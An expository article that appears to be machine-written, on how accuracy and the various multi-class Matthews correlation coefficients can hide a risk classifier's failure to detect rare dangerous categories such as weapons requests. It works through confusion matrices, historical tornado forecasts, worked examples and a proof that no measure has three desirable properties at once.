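# The multi-class Matthews correlation coefficient and the detection of rare dangerous classes in AI risk classifiers

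## Risk classifiers, confusion matrices and accuracy

The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) summarizes all of a classifier's right and wrong answers in a single number that allows for what guessing would have achieved. Researchers often recommend it over accuracy, the share of answers that are right, when some classes are much larger than others. This imbalance is severe for risk classifiers, the models that AI developers use to sort prompts, responses or actions into harm categories or "benign" so that a system can block, flag or allow them. Most of the items are benign, and the most dangerous categories may appear only a few times in ten thousand. Whether a high MCC shows that a classifier catches those few depends largely on how the coefficient is calculated, which starts from simpler quantities.

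### What a risk classifier does

Llama Guard 3, a publicly available classifier from Meta, is a typical case. *The Safety-Aware Denoiser for Text Diffusion Models* (2026) uses it to count harmful outputs. The classifier takes a response, with or without its prompt, and returns "safe" or "unsafe". It can also name one of fourteen hazard categories, numbered S1 to S14. If every item gets exactly one label, there are fifteen classes, fourteen of them harmful.

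In a deployed system, the classifier usually runs alongside the main model. It may screen prompts before the main model answers, screen answers before the user receives them, or, where the model acts as an agent, check actions before the system executes them. *UniSAFE* (2026), a safety benchmark for models that handle both text and images, distinguishes system-level refusals, in which the system blocks the request and returns an error message or nothing, from model-level refusals, in which the model replies that it will not help. A risk classifier set to block prompts causes system-level refusals. A false alarm blocks an ordinary request, while a missed harmful prompt leaves only the main model's own training and any later filter to prevent a harmful answer.

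In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had paused general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, which did not yet meet the standard that more capable models require. CyberScoop quotes the passage in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026).

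The most harmful categories are often the rarest. Insults are common online, but few people want help with a weapon, and fewer still ask for it outright. Yet one useful answer to a weapons request may do more harm than hundreds of rude messages. A category's frequency is therefore a poor guide to its importance, and a measure that weights categories by frequency will give too little weight to the rare, dangerous ones.

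### Scores and labels

Most classifiers produce a score and then convert it to a label. *Selecting a Classification Performance Measure* (Hand, Christen and Ziyad, 2024) describes the two-class version, in which a function maps each object to a number, and the object goes into class 1 if the number exceeds a threshold t and into class 0 otherwise. Suppose a prompt gets a weapons score of 0.30. The same model lets the prompt through if the threshold is 0.5 and blocks it if the threshold is 0.2. The operator chooses the threshold, and the choice ought to depend on how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm.

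According to Grandini, Bagli and Visani (2020), in *Metrics for Multi-Class Classification*, the most common rule for more than two classes is to assign each item to the class with the highest probability. If a model gives a prompt 0.55 for benign, 0.30 for weapons, 0.10 for harassment and 0.05 for self-harm, the prompt's label under this rule is "benign". The label does not include the 0.30 for weapons, so someone who sees only the labels cannot tell this prompt from one that the model scored 0.99 for benign. Hand and colleagues call performance measures "crisp" if they depend on labels issued at a particular threshold. The MCC and all the measures defined below are crisp.

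### The confusion matrix

A confusion matrix is a table that counts how many items of each true class received each predicted label. A small real one comes from *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026), a study of biosecurity risks in language models, which needed an automatic way to tell refusals from compliant answers. The researchers sampled 200 responses from 32 models and had two people label them, settling disagreements by discussion. They then tried a crude classifier that labels a response a refusal if it contains any of 31 set phrases, such as "I cannot". The rates they published correspond to these counts, with true classes in rows and predicted ones in columns:

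| True class | Labelled refusal | Labelled compliance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 53 | 41 | 94 |
| Compliance | 4 | 102 | 106 |
| Total | 57 | 143 | 200 |

Five of the basic quantities follow directly.

- Prevalence is the share of all items that truly belong to a class. For refusals it is 94/200, or 47%.
- Recall is the share of a class's true items that the classifier labels correctly: 53/94, or 56.4%. One minus recall is the miss rate, here 43.6%.
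- Precision is the share of items given a label that truly belong to that class: 53/57, or 93.0%.
- Accuracy is the share of all items labelled correctly: (53 + 102)/200, or 77.5%.
- F1 is the harmonic mean of precision P and recall R for one class, 2PR/(P + R). For refusals it comes to 0.70.

The keyword method is nearly always right when it reports a refusal, but it misses more than four refusals in ten, mostly those the model worded indirectly. F1 uses the harmonic mean to penalize this kind of imbalance between precision and recall. Grandini and colleagues compare a model whose precision and recall are both 80% with one at 60% and 100%. The ordinary average is 80% for both models, but F1 is 80% for the first and 75% for the second.

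Precision depends heavily on prevalence, which was close to a half in the refusal sample. Hand and colleagues give an example with a much lower prevalence, in which one transaction in 1,000 is fraudulent. A fraud detector correctly labels 99% of fraudulent transactions and 99% of legitimate ones. Out of 100,000 transactions, it catches 99 of the 100 frauds but also flags 999 legitimate payments. About 91% of its alarms are false, so its precision is about 9%, although its recall and accuracy are both 99%.

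The remaining two measures are averages over classes and are only of interest with a larger table. Grandini and colleagues give one with 1,550 items in four classes of very unequal size. The recalls and precisions in the margins are calculated from the counts.

| True class | Labelled a | Labelled b | Labelled c | Labelled d | Total | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 5 | 23 | 17 | 17 | 62 | 8.1% |
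| b | 10 | 540 | 21 | 14 | 585 | 92.3% |
| c | 166 | 96 | 436 | 110 | 808 | 54.0% |
| d | 1 | 2 | 5 | 87 | 95 | 91.6% |
| Total | 182 | 661 | 479 | 228 | 1,550 | |
| Precision | 2.7% | 81.7% | 91.0% | 38.2% | | |

Accuracy is the sum of the diagonal divided by the total, 1,068/1,550, or 68.9%. Balanced accuracy is the unweighted average of the four recalls, 61.5%. Opitz (2024), in *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics*, explains that balanced accuracy estimates the chance that the classifier correctly labels a random item from a randomly chosen class. It also equals the accuracy on a test reweighted so that all classes are equally common.

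Macro-F1 is the plain average of the classes' F1 scores, which here are 0.04, 0.87, 0.68 and 0.54, giving 0.53. Some authors, including Grandini and colleagues, use the same name for the harmonic mean of average precision and average recall, which gives 0.57 on this table. Opitz cites a proof that the two can differ by as much as 0.5. Opitz also examined 42 overview papers from SemEval, an annual set of competitions in language processing, and found that macro-F1 was the most common metric but that under a quarter of the papers printed any formula. One competing team reported that it had not known which macro-F1 the organizers were using.

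Balanced accuracy and macro-F1 are both lower than accuracy on this table, as they should be given the poor result on class a. But a reader who saw only the 61.5% would probably not guess that the classifier finds only one in twelve items of class a. The test set fixes the row totals, so a two-class matrix has two numbers that can vary between classifiers, as Hand and colleagues point out. By the same reasoning, a four-class matrix has twelve, three in each row. Some loss of information is therefore unavoidable, because any single figure has the same value for many different matrices. Which differences between matrices are lost depends on the measure chosen.

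(A caution for anyone who checks these definitions against the literature: Opitz and Hand and colleagues put predicted classes in the rows, so their row sums are column sums here.)

### Ten weapons items in ten thousand

A hypothetical test set illustrates the difficulty, using round numbers for easy arithmetic. Of its 10,000 items, 9,000 are benign, 700 are harassment, 290 concern self-harm and 10 concern weapons.

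Classifier A labels all 10 weapons items as benign and everything else correctly. Classifier B labels every weapons, harassment and self-harm item correctly, but it labels 100 benign items as weapons.

| | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 99.9% | 99.0% |
| Recall on weapons | 0% | 100% |

An operator who installed the filter to stop weapons requests would choose B if a hundred false alarms were tolerable, but A ranks first on accuracy because its error rate is a tenth of B's.

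This happens because accuracy is the average of the class recalls, weighted by the prevalence of each class. Benign items make up 90% of the test, so their recall gets 90% of the weight, while recall on weapons items gets 0.1%. Missing every weapons item therefore lowers accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points, while B's mistakes on about one benign item in ninety lower it by a full point. Accuracy counts all errors equally, so B would have scored higher only if it had caught the 10 weapons items with fewer than 10 false alarms.

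Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) show in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* that, for two classes, ranking classifiers by accuracy implicitly treats both kinds of error as equally bad. Let a false alarm have a loss of c and a miss a loss of 1 − c, and let R be the average loss per item. When c is one half, accuracy is exactly 1 − 2R, so ranking classifiers by accuracy is the same as ranking them by average loss with equal losses for both errors. Hardly anyone would accept that assumption for a weapons filter if it were stated explicitly.

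The large class also makes high accuracy easy to reach. A program that labelled all 10,000 items benign without reading them would be 90% accurate. Hand and colleagues similarly note that a 1% error rate is unimpressive if 99% of the objects belong to one class.

Another of their examples is more troubling, because no class in it is rare. For every combination of symptoms, between 45% and 49% of people are sick. The most accurate rule is to declare everyone healthy, which is right more than half the time but finds no one who is sick. Similarly, if weapons requests resemble innocent chemistry questions so closely that "benign" is always the more likely answer, the most accurate risk classifier never issues the label "weapons". So relying on accuracy can do harm even before anyone reports a result, because a team that tunes its thresholds for accuracy may end up building classifier A.

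Accuracy is still a useful statistic for some purposes. It is easy to interpret, as the probability that the classifier labels a randomly drawn item correctly. Grandini and colleagues consider it the right indicator for someone who wants to classify as many items correctly as possible and does not mind which classes the errors fall in. A weapons filter has a different purpose, because it matters which classes its errors fall in.

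Researchers have long reported accuracy anyway. Hand and colleagues cite Adrien Jamain's 2004 doctoral thesis at Imperial College London, a meta-analysis of studies comparing classification methods, in which about 97% of the reported performance results were error rates (one minus accuracy). Later surveys measured different things, so they can't be combined with that figure to establish a trend, but they show that the preference for accuracy continued. *A critical analysis of metrics used for measuring progress in artificial intelligence* (2020) looked at benchmark datasets and found that accuracy, where it was reported, was the only top-level metric 83.1% of the time. Flores and colleagues used a language model to review 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences. For two-class problems, accuracy was the most common metric at a general machine-learning conference and at one on fairness and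 accountability, with a share above one half at each. Researchers at the third, a health conference, preferred a measure of how well the scores rank positive cases above negative ones.

Researchers who abandon accuracy usually cite class imbalance. In several of the explanations Opitz collected, they say little more than that the labels are imbalanced, then report macro-F1 or the MCC. Imbalance explains why they wanted a different metric, but one still has to work out whether that metric would rank B above A.

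## How the Matthews coefficient is computed for two classes and for many

### From tornadoes to RNA

The coefficient is much older than its name, and its history begins with a rare and dangerous class, tornadoes. In 1884 John Finley, a sergeant in the US Army Signal Corps, published the results of three months of tornado forecasts for 18 districts of the central and eastern United States. *The Finley Affair* (Murphy, 1996) pools these results into a single table, shown here with the true classes in rows.

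| What happened | Forecast tornado | Forecast no tornado | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tornado | 28 | 23 | 51 |
| No tornado | 72 | 2,680 | 2,752 |
| Total | 100 | 2,703 | 2,803 |

Finley's tornado forecasts were right 96.6% of the time. Two months later G. K. Gilbert pointed out that a forecaster who predicted "no tornado" on all 2,803 occasions would have been right 98.2% of the time. Several people then proposed scores that gave such a forecaster no credit, including the mathematician M. H. Doolittle in 1885. Murphy shows that Doolittle's score equals the product of two differences. Finley had forecast a tornado before 54.9% of the tornadoes but on only 2.6% of the occasions without one, a difference of 0.523. A tornado followed 28.0% of the tornado forecasts but only 0.9% of the others, a difference of 0.271. The product, 0.142, is the square of the ordinary correlation between forecasts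 and events. A modern paper would report that correlation, 0.377, as the MCC.

*Misunderstood and Unattributed* (Armistead, 2016) credits American scholars of the 1880s with anticipating better-known work by Galton, Pearson, Yule and Fisher. Doolittle's score is one example. *Looking Into the i of the Storm* (Beh, 2024) identifies it, for tables of this size, with the "mean square contingency" that the statistician Karl Pearson introduced in 1904. Statisticians came to call the unsquared version the phi coefficient. *The Phi-coefficient, the Tetrachoric Correlation Coefficient, and the Pearson-Yule Debate* (Ekström, 2011) lists Pearson (1900), Boas (1909) and Yule (1912) as its independent inventors, though Pearson claimed it later. The biochemist Brian Matthews used the coefficient in 1975 to compare a protein's predicted and observed structures. His definition is identical to Yule's, as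 *The Dutch Draw* (2022) notes. Machine-learning researchers took it up widely only in the 2000s, according to Grandini and colleagues.

Doolittle had also considered forecasts with three or more possible outcomes and concluded that "no single numerical expression can be a proper solution of such a problem". The philosopher C. S. Peirce, who had also written about Finley's forecasts, said he had a solution. The version that most people now mean by multi-class MCC came 120 years later from Jan Gorodkin, who worked on RNA. Gorodkin explains in the abstract that biologists with several categories often reduced them to two by asking only whether an item belonged to one particular category, which lost information. For example, a program that predicts which bases of an RNA molecule pair up may label unreliable predictions "unknown", which makes three categories to score.

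### Two classes: correlating zeros and ones

The two-class formula follows from Pearson's correlation, which is the covariance of two variables divided by the product of their standard deviations. For each of n items, let x be 1 if the item truly belongs to the class of interest and 0 if not, and let y be 1 if the classifier assigns it to that class and 0 if not. Let a be the number of items truly in the class, b the number the classifier assigns to it, and TP (the true positives) the number in both.

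The mean of x is then a/n and the mean of y is b/n. The product xy is 1 only for the true positives, so its mean is TP/n. The covariance is the mean of the product minus the product of the means, TP/n − ab/n². Since squaring a 0 or a 1 changes nothing, the variance of x is a/n − a²/n², or a(n − a)/n², and the variance of y is b(n − b)/n². After division the factors of n² cancel:

binary MCC = (n·TP − ab) / √(a(n − a) · b(n − b))

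Most papers print an algebraically equivalent version that uses the four cells of the confusion matrix. FN is the number of misses, FP is the number of false alarms, and TN is the number of items the classifier correctly leaves out of the class. The numerator becomes TP·TN − FP·FN, and the denominator is the square root of the product of the two row totals and the two column totals.

For example, the keyword method for detecting refusals has n = 200, a = 94, b = 57 and TP = 53. The numerator is 200 × 53 − 94 × 57 = 5,242, the denominator is √(94 × 106 × 57 × 143), or about 9,012, and the coefficient is 0.58. The F1 score for the same table is 0.70 for refusals and 0.82 for compliant answers, while the binary MCC is 0.58 whichever class is treated as positive. Ekström proves more generally that replacing the labels 0 and 1 with any two different numbers can change only the coefficient's sign.

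Yule and Pearson once quarrelled bitterly over whether to turn classes into numbers like this. Yule took the classes as they stood, writing that people who have died of smallpox "are all equally dead". Pearson regarded recovery and death as a crude measure of the severity of the attack, which is continuous, and preferred a coefficient that estimates the correlation between the hidden continuous variables. On Pearson's table of 2,081 smallpox patients, vaccinated or not, phi is 0.3 and Pearson's coefficient is 0.6. Ekström shows that once the row and column totals are fixed, each coefficient determines the other, so much less was at stake than either man believed. But since 0.3 and 0.6 describe the same patients, neither should be treated as meaningful in isolation.

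### Many classes: the angle between two tables

With four classes, a single column of numbers no longer works, because coding benign as 1, harassment as 2, self-harm as 3 and weapons as 4 would make the correlation depend on an order the classes don't have. Gorodkin instead gave each class its own column. *Good Classification Measures and How to Find Them* (Gösgens, Zhiyanov and colleagues, 2022) derives the formula from this idea in a few lines of geometry.

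Each label first becomes a row with a 1 in the column for its class and 0s elsewhere. If the columns stand for benign, harassment, self-harm and weapons, a weapons item has the true row (0, 0, 0, 1). If the classifier labels it benign, its predicted row is (1, 0, 0, 0). Stacking the rows for all n items produces two tables of the same shape, one for the true labels and one for the predicted labels.

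The next step is to subtract the mean of each column from every entry in it. If a_k items truly belong to class k and b_k items receive that label, the column means are a_k/n in the true table and b_k/n in the predicted one. On the constructed test of 10,000 items, the column means in the true table are 0.9, 0.07, 0.029 and 0.001, so a weapons item's row in that table becomes (−0.9, −0.07, −0.029, 0.999). Ordinary covariance also subtracts the mean from each variable.

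Finally, treat each table as one long list of numbers and take the cosine of the angle between the two lists. A cosine is the sum of the products of matching entries, divided by the product of the two lengths. Before the means come off, the sum of products is simply c, the number of items labelled correctly, because a row contributes 1 if its two labels agree and 0 if they differ. Subtracting the means lowers the sum to c − Σ a_k b_k / n, where Σ adds over the classes. By the same argument, the squared length of the true table is n − Σ a_k² / n, and that of the predicted table is n − Σ b_k² / n. Multiplying top and bottom by n gives:

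multi-class MCC = (n·c − Σ a_k b_k) / √((n² − Σ a_k²)(n² − Σ b_k²))

With two classes, the multi-class formula reduces to the binary one. The second column of each table has the 0s and 1s of the first swapped, so the numerator and denominator both double and their ratio stays the same.

Gorodkin's published formula looks different because it sums over three indices at once, but the sum simplifies to n·c − Σ a_k b_k. His definition also weights the covariance of each class. The documentation of the accompanying software at RTH sets every weight to one over the number of classes, and equal weights cancel. It also gives a three-class example that readers can check by hand, with 1,910 items, 1,630 of them on the diagonal. The program prints 1,613,192, 2,127,864 and 2,145,578, which match the numerator and the two factors under the square root and give a coefficient of 0.75.

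Grandini and colleagues cite as an advantage that the coefficient includes every entry of the confusion matrix, which is a fair description for two classes. With more classes, the entries affect the coefficient only through the number of correct predictions and the row and column totals. Two classifiers that match on those figures get the same multi-class MCC, even if their errors are distributed differently within the matrix.

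### The calculation for classifiers A and B

Classifier A's only errors are the 10 weapons items it labels benign, and B's are the 100 benign items it labels weapons. Their class totals are:

| | Benign | Harassment | Self-harm | Weapons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True items (a_k) | 9,000 | 700 | 290 | 10 |
| Labels issued by A (b_k) | 9,010 | 700 | 290 | 0 |
| Labels issued by B (b_k) | 8,900 | 700 | 290 | 110 |

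For A, n is 10,000 and c is 9,990, so n·c is 99,900,000. The sum of the products a_k b_k is

9,000 × 9,010 + 700 × 700 + 290 × 290 + 10 × 0 = 81,664,100

and the numerator is the difference, 18,235,900. The squares of the true totals add up to 81,574,200, which leaves 18,425,800 after subtraction from n², or 100,000,000. The squares of A's own totals add up to 81,754,200, which leaves 18,245,800. The square root of the product of these two remainders is about 18,335,579. Dividing 18,235,900 by it gives a multi-class MCC of about 0.9946.

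For B, c is 9,900, and the same steps give 18,324,800 divided by about 19,294,330, or 0.950. A therefore has a higher MCC than B, as well as higher accuracy.

### The range

The coefficient is a cosine, so it cannot exceed 1, and it reaches 1 only when every label is correct. It is 0 when the number of correct labels equals the number expected from the class totals alone. These two points are the same for any number of classes, but the minimum value varies.

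With two classes the minimum is −1, which a classifier earns by swapping the two labels on every item. The predicted table is then the exact opposite of the true one. Once the true labels include three or more classes, no set of predictions can be the exact opposite, because each class would have to change places with all the others at once. The score for being wrong about everything then depends on where the errors go. Gösgens and colleagues give two small matrices, each with four items in three classes and nothing on the diagonal:

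| | Labelled 1 | Labelled 2 | Labelled 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *First matrix:* class 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| class 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| class 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| *Second matrix:* class 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| class 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| class 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The first scores −0.5 and the second −0.6. The spread can be wider on an unbalanced test. Suppose a classifier labels all 9,000 benign items in the constructed test as harassment and all the harmful items as benign. It gets every item wrong, and its MCC is −0.84. If it labels the benign items as weapons instead, it still gets every item wrong, but its MCC is −0.50. A negative value shows that a classifier did worse than its class totals would suggest, but it is hard to tell how much worse, and negative values are not worth comparing between test sets.

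Even with two classes, a classifier that uses a label more often than the class occurs cannot reach the maximum of 1, and Ekström works out the limits. If 20% of the items belong to a class and the classifier assigns 80% to it, the binary MCC can't exceed 0.25. Finley made 100 tornado forecasts, and 51 tornadoes occurred. If all 51 had occurred on days and in districts for which he forecast one, the coefficient would have risen from 0.377 to only 0.71.

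### When the denominator is zero

A program that labels all 10,000 items benign has a numerator of 10,000 × 9,000 − 9,000 × 10,000, which is 0. The denominator is also 0, because every item is in one predicted class, so the squares of the predicted totals add up to n². The formula then gives 0/0, and the usual and sensible convention is to set the coefficient to 0. Ekström does this because a constant has no covariance with anything. Gösgens and colleagues do it when only one of the two sets of labels is constant, reasoning that constant labels should score the same as random ones, which average 0. Grandini and colleagues show a classifier of this kind with an accuracy of 0.80 and an MCC of 0. *The Dutch Draw* instead leaves the binary coefficient undefined.

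Sources agree less on how to score a test when the true labels and the predicted labels are both constant. Suppose a developer tests for false alarms using only benign prompts, and the classifier labels them all benign. This perfect result scores 1 under the rule of Gösgens and colleagues and 0 under Ekström's, while *The Dutch Draw* gives it no score. Under the first rule, a single false alarm would drop the score from 1 to 0, because only the true labels would still be constant. The coefficient therefore has no useful meaning on a test set with one class.

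The denominator of the multi-class formula is zero only if all items have the same true label or all receive the same predicted label. Classifier A never predicts "weapons", but its other predictions vary, so the coefficient calculated above is defined. The empty column adds zero to each sum. However, a separate binary MCC for weapons against everything else is 0/0, which matters for some of the other coefficients that share the name.

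### Other coefficients with the same name

Tamura, Itaya and colleagues (2025) write in *Statistical Inference of the Matthews Correlation Coefficient for Multiclass Classification* that the MCC for many classes still lacks "clear definitions", although researchers use several versions. All of them start by comparing each class with all the others combined, which turns one confusion matrix for r classes into r two-class matrices. They differ in when they combine the results.

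Macro-averaged MCC is the plain average of the r binary coefficients. For classifier B, these are 0.948 for benign, 1 for harassment, 1 for self-harm and 0.300 for weapons, which average 0.812. For classifier A, they are 0.994, 1, 1 and, for weapons, 0/0, which is undefined. If the evaluator follows the usual convention and counts 0/0 as 0, A's average is 0.749. If the evaluator's software skips undefined classes, A's average is 0.998. Which classifier ranks higher therefore depends on an undocumented choice.

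A variant weights each class by its number of true items. The meteorologist H. H. Clayton did something similar in 1891, when he applied one of Gilbert's scores to each type of weather and averaged the results, weighted by frequency. Murphy reports that Clayton was dissatisfied with this and argued for weighting each type by its importance, even if the weights had to be somewhat arbitrary.

Micro-averaging adds up the small matrices before calculating anything. Tamura and colleagues find no universally accepted definition of it. In the simplest version, one pools the counts. Every correct item is a true positive for one class, and every error is a miss for one class and a false alarm for another. The pooled matrix therefore has c true positives, n − c misses, n − c false alarms and (r − 2)n + c true negatives. When these go into the binary formula, nearly everything cancels and the result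 is:

(r × accuracy − 1) / (r − 1)

This version is accuracy on a different scale, so it ranks classifiers on any given test in the same order as accuracy does. Its minimum for r classes is −1/(r − 1), or −1/3 for four classes. The program that labels everything benign scores 0.867. Tamura and colleagues reject this version because it loses the properties for which people choose the MCC.

Their alternative is to pool the covariances and variances instead of the counts. It separately sums the r covariances, the r variances of the true labels and the r variances of the predicted labels, then divides once. The result is exactly Gorodkin's coefficient, which is therefore a kind of micro-average. It combines the classes before dividing, whereas the macro-average divides for each class first.

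Another generalization starts from the two differences whose product is Doolittle's score. The binary MCC is their geometric mean, and Powers, in *Evaluation* (2020), extends both differences to many classes and takes their geometric mean. Because precision is undefined for a label that a classifier never uses, the extension assumes, unless one explicitly allows otherwise, that every class has both true and predicted items, an assumption that Classifier A violates.

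On the constructed test the versions come out as follows.

| Version | Classifier A | Classifier B | Everything labelled benign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-class MCC (Gorodkin) | 0.995 | 0.950 | 0 |
| Macro-averaged, undefined classes count as 0 | 0.749 | 0.812 | 0 |
| Macro-averaged, undefined classes left out | 0.998 | 0.812 | no value |
| Average weighted by class size | 0.994 | 0.953 | 0 |
| Micro-averaged from pooled counts | 0.999 | 0.987 | 0.867 |
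| Binary MCC, benign against all harmful classes | 0.994 | 0.948 | 0 |

The versions can also give different results on real data, though the differences are usually smaller. Gösgens and colleagues ranked seven algorithms on a standard set of film reviews with five grades of sentiment. Gorodkin's coefficient placed one algorithm third and another fourth, and the macro-average reversed them. The two versions also differed on the order of the fifth and sixth models on an image classification leaderboard, where one would expect the least disagreement because all classes were the same size. Gösgens and colleagues advise against averaging, but prefer the macro-average if an average must be used.

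A reader who finds "MCC" in a paper on risk classifiers should therefore look first for the formula or the name of the software function, and then for the classes that were scored. Many evaluations merge all the harm categories into one before scoring. The result is a binary MCC for harmful against benign, which doesn't count a weapons item mislabelled as harassment as an error. If the figure is a macro-average, the treatment of labels that the classifier never issued can affect it more than anything else, as it does for A. A published confusion matrix settles all these questions, since anyone can compute every version from it. Without one, the reader can still check whether (r × accuracy − 1) / (r − 1) equals the reported figure. If it does, the reported MCC is very probably just the accuracy rescaled.

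## What correcting for chance achieves

Classifier A never detects a weapons item, yet its MCC is higher than classifier B's. This is a serious drawback of the coefficient for anyone choosing a weapons filter. Researchers still have good reasons for recommending it. They developed these reasons for two-class problems, where most of them hold.

### The argument for two classes

The argument is that a score should give no credit for guessing the larger class, should depend on all four cells of the confusion matrix, and should be high only when the classifier does well on both classes. A measure that omits a cell can't reflect a failure there. Accuracy gives credit for guessing the larger class, as Gilbert showed with Finley's tornado forecasts. F1 equals 2TP/(2TP + FP + FN), so the true negatives (TN) have no effect on it.

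In *The advantages of the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) over F1 score*, Chicco and Jurman (2020) argue that the MCC meets all three demands and that every scientific field should prefer it to accuracy and F1 for two-class problems. Their main evidence is six invented results, each for 100 patients, with "sick" as the positive class. The table below adds a last column, calculated from their counts.

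| Case | Sick patients found | Healthy patients cleared | Accuracy | F1 | MCC | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 of 91 | 0 of 9 | 0.90 | 0.95 | −0.03 | 0.49 |
| 2 | 5 of 75 | 19 of 25 | 0.24 | 0.12 | −0.24 | 0.41 |
| 3 | 47 of 50 | 5 of 50 | 0.52 | 0.66 | 0.07 | 0.52 |
| 4 | 10 of 50 | 46 of 50 | 0.56 | 0.31 | 0.17 | 0.56 |
| 5 | 9 of 10 | 1 of 90 | 0.10 | 0.17 | −0.19 | 0.46 |
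| 6 | 2 of 11 | 88 of 89 | 0.90 | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.59 |

All six classifiers perform poorly, and the MCC is low for each. Yet accuracy is 0.90 in case 1, where the classifier correctly identifies none of the healthy patients, and in case 6, where it finds two of the eleven sick patients. F1 is 0.95 in case 1 and a passable 0.66 in case 3.

Chicco and Jurman also trained five classifiers on real gene-expression data from 62 people, 40 with colon cancer and 22 without. They ran each classifier ten times, testing it on a fifth of the data, and averaged the results. A nearest-neighbour method had the highest accuracy (0.80) and the highest F1 (0.87). It found 92% of the cancers but cleared only 52% of the healthy people. Gradient boosting, which builds its prediction from many small decision trees, found 85% and cleared 69%. It had the highest MCC, at 0.55 against 0.48 for the nearest-neighbour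 method. Chicco and Jurman think this is the right order, but a doctor who fears a missed cancer more than an unnecessary follow-up could reasonably choose the nearest-neighbour method. Each test also involved only about a dozen people, so classifying a few of them differently could have reversed the ranking.

These examples are strong evidence against accuracy, but weaker evidence that the MCC is better than other alternatives. Random labels have a balanced accuracy of 0.5 on average when there are two classes, and balanced accuracy stays between 0.41 and 0.59 in all six cases, so it would have exposed the same failures. F1 misleads only in cases 1 and 3, where the positive class includes at least half the patients. In a risk classifier, the positive class, "harmful", is normally the small one. Chicco and Jurman show that as TN grows without limit, the MCC approaches TP/√((TP + FN)(TP +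 FP)), which is the geometric mean of precision and recall. F1 is the harmonic mean of the same two, so for a rare class the two measures contain nearly the same information.

*Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics* (2022) raises a different objection, that expected cost is a better measure than the MCC. Expected cost is the average penalty for a classifier's decisions when each kind of error has an explicit penalty. Chicco and co-authors have called the MCC the most informative single score for a two-class classifier that issues labels, but their comparison did not include expected cost.

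The MCC is high only when the classifier does well on both classes, and Doolittle's two differences make this precise. One difference is the sum of the two classes' recalls minus 1, and the other is the sum of their precisions minus 1. The product of these differences is the square of the MCC. Neither difference can exceed 1, so if the MCC is positive, both must be at least as large as its square, and so must each recall and each precision. An MCC of 0.9 therefore guarantees that both recalls and both precisions are at least 81%.

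This guarantee is valuable, and accuracy offers nothing comparable, but it weakens quickly at lower MCC values. A detector that finds only 5 of the 10 weapons items in a set of 10,000 and raises no false alarms still has a binary MCC of 0.71. With more than two classes, the guarantee disappears, as classifier A shows.

### The constant baseline

The requirement that guessing should earn no credit also has an exact version, which Gösgens and colleagues call the constant baseline. They consider it perhaps the most important of the less obvious properties a measure can have. Suppose the number of items receiving each predicted label is fixed, and the labels are then assigned at random. A measure has a constant baseline if, for any set of true labels, its average over all such assignments is the same whatever those numbers are. The average may depend on the number of classes. The definition excludes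 the case in which every item gets the same label.

For any number of classes, the MCC averages exactly 0 when labels are assigned at random. If b_k of the n items receive label k at random, each of the a_k items that truly belong to class k has a b_k/n chance of receiving it, so on average a_k b_k/n of them are labelled correctly. Summed over the classes, the number of correct labels, c, averages Σ a_k b_k/n, so the numerator of the coefficient, n·c − Σ a_k b_k, averages zero. The denominator depends only on the class totals, which are the same for every such assignment, so the average MCC is also 0.

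By the same calculation, the average accuracy of random labels is Σ a_k b_k/n², which depends heavily on how often each label is used. On the constructed test of 10,000 items, random labels that use the four classes equally often are 25% accurate on average. Random labels drawn in the true proportions are 81.6% accurate, and random labels that are 99% "benign" and 1% "weapons" are 89.1% accurate. F1 instead rises when a random guesser flags more items as harmful. With 1,000 harmful items in the test, flagging 1,000 items at random gives an average F1 of 0.10, and flagging 5,000 gives 0.17.

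This explains case 1 in Chicco and Jurman's table, where the classifier labels 99 of the 100 patients sick. Shuffling those labels among the patients would give an average accuracy of 0.90 and an average F1 of 0.95, so chance alone would produce scores as high as the classifier's.

Other measures have a constant baseline too. For balanced accuracy it is one divided by the number of classes, or 0.25 on the constructed test. For Cohen's kappa, which Cohen introduced in 1960 to measure agreement between two judges, it is 0. Kappa subtracts the same quantity as the MCC but divides by something simpler:

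kappa = (accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance), where chance = Σ a_k b_k / n²

Macro-F1 is a partial exception. Opitz shows that random labels cannot average a macro-F1 above one divided by the number of classes, and that they reach this limit only when their class frequencies match the true ones.

A constant baseline fixes the score for labels unrelated to the items, but it doesn't determine how a measure should rank two classifiers that are both far better than chance, as A and B are.

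### An impossibility theorem

Gösgens and colleagues consider three attractive properties, including a constant baseline, and prove that no measure has all three, even for two classes.

Monotonicity means that correcting one error always raises the score. The distance property means that the shortfall from a perfect score behaves like a distance, so the shortfall between two sets of labels is never more than the sum of their shortfalls from a third. Accuracy has both properties. The distance property is useful because the "true" labels in a safety test usually come from people, who make mistakes. If annotators mislabel 2% of the items and a classifier disagrees with the annotators on 3%, the classifier is wrong on at most 5%.

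The proof needs only a test of n items with a single weapons item among them. Let a perfect score be 1, and give names to three other scores:

- u is the score for missing the weapons item and raising one false alarm.
- v is the score for finding it and raising one false alarm.
- w is the score for missing it and raising two false alarms.

Someone who flags one item at random finds the weapons item with probability 1/n. Someone who flags two at random finds it with probability 2/n. A constant baseline requires both guessers to have the same average score, which after multiplication by n gives:

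1 + (n − 1)u = 2v + (n − 2)w

One set of labels flags only the first item, another flags only the second, and a third flags both. The distance between the first two sets is 1 − u. Going through the third set takes two steps, each of length 1 − v, because a distance is the same in either direction. The direct route can't be longer, so 1 − u ≤ 2(1 − v), or 2v ≤ 1 + u. Substituting this into the equation above gives u ≤ w. But w is the score with the extra false alarm, so monotonicity requires u > w, and the three properties can't all hold.

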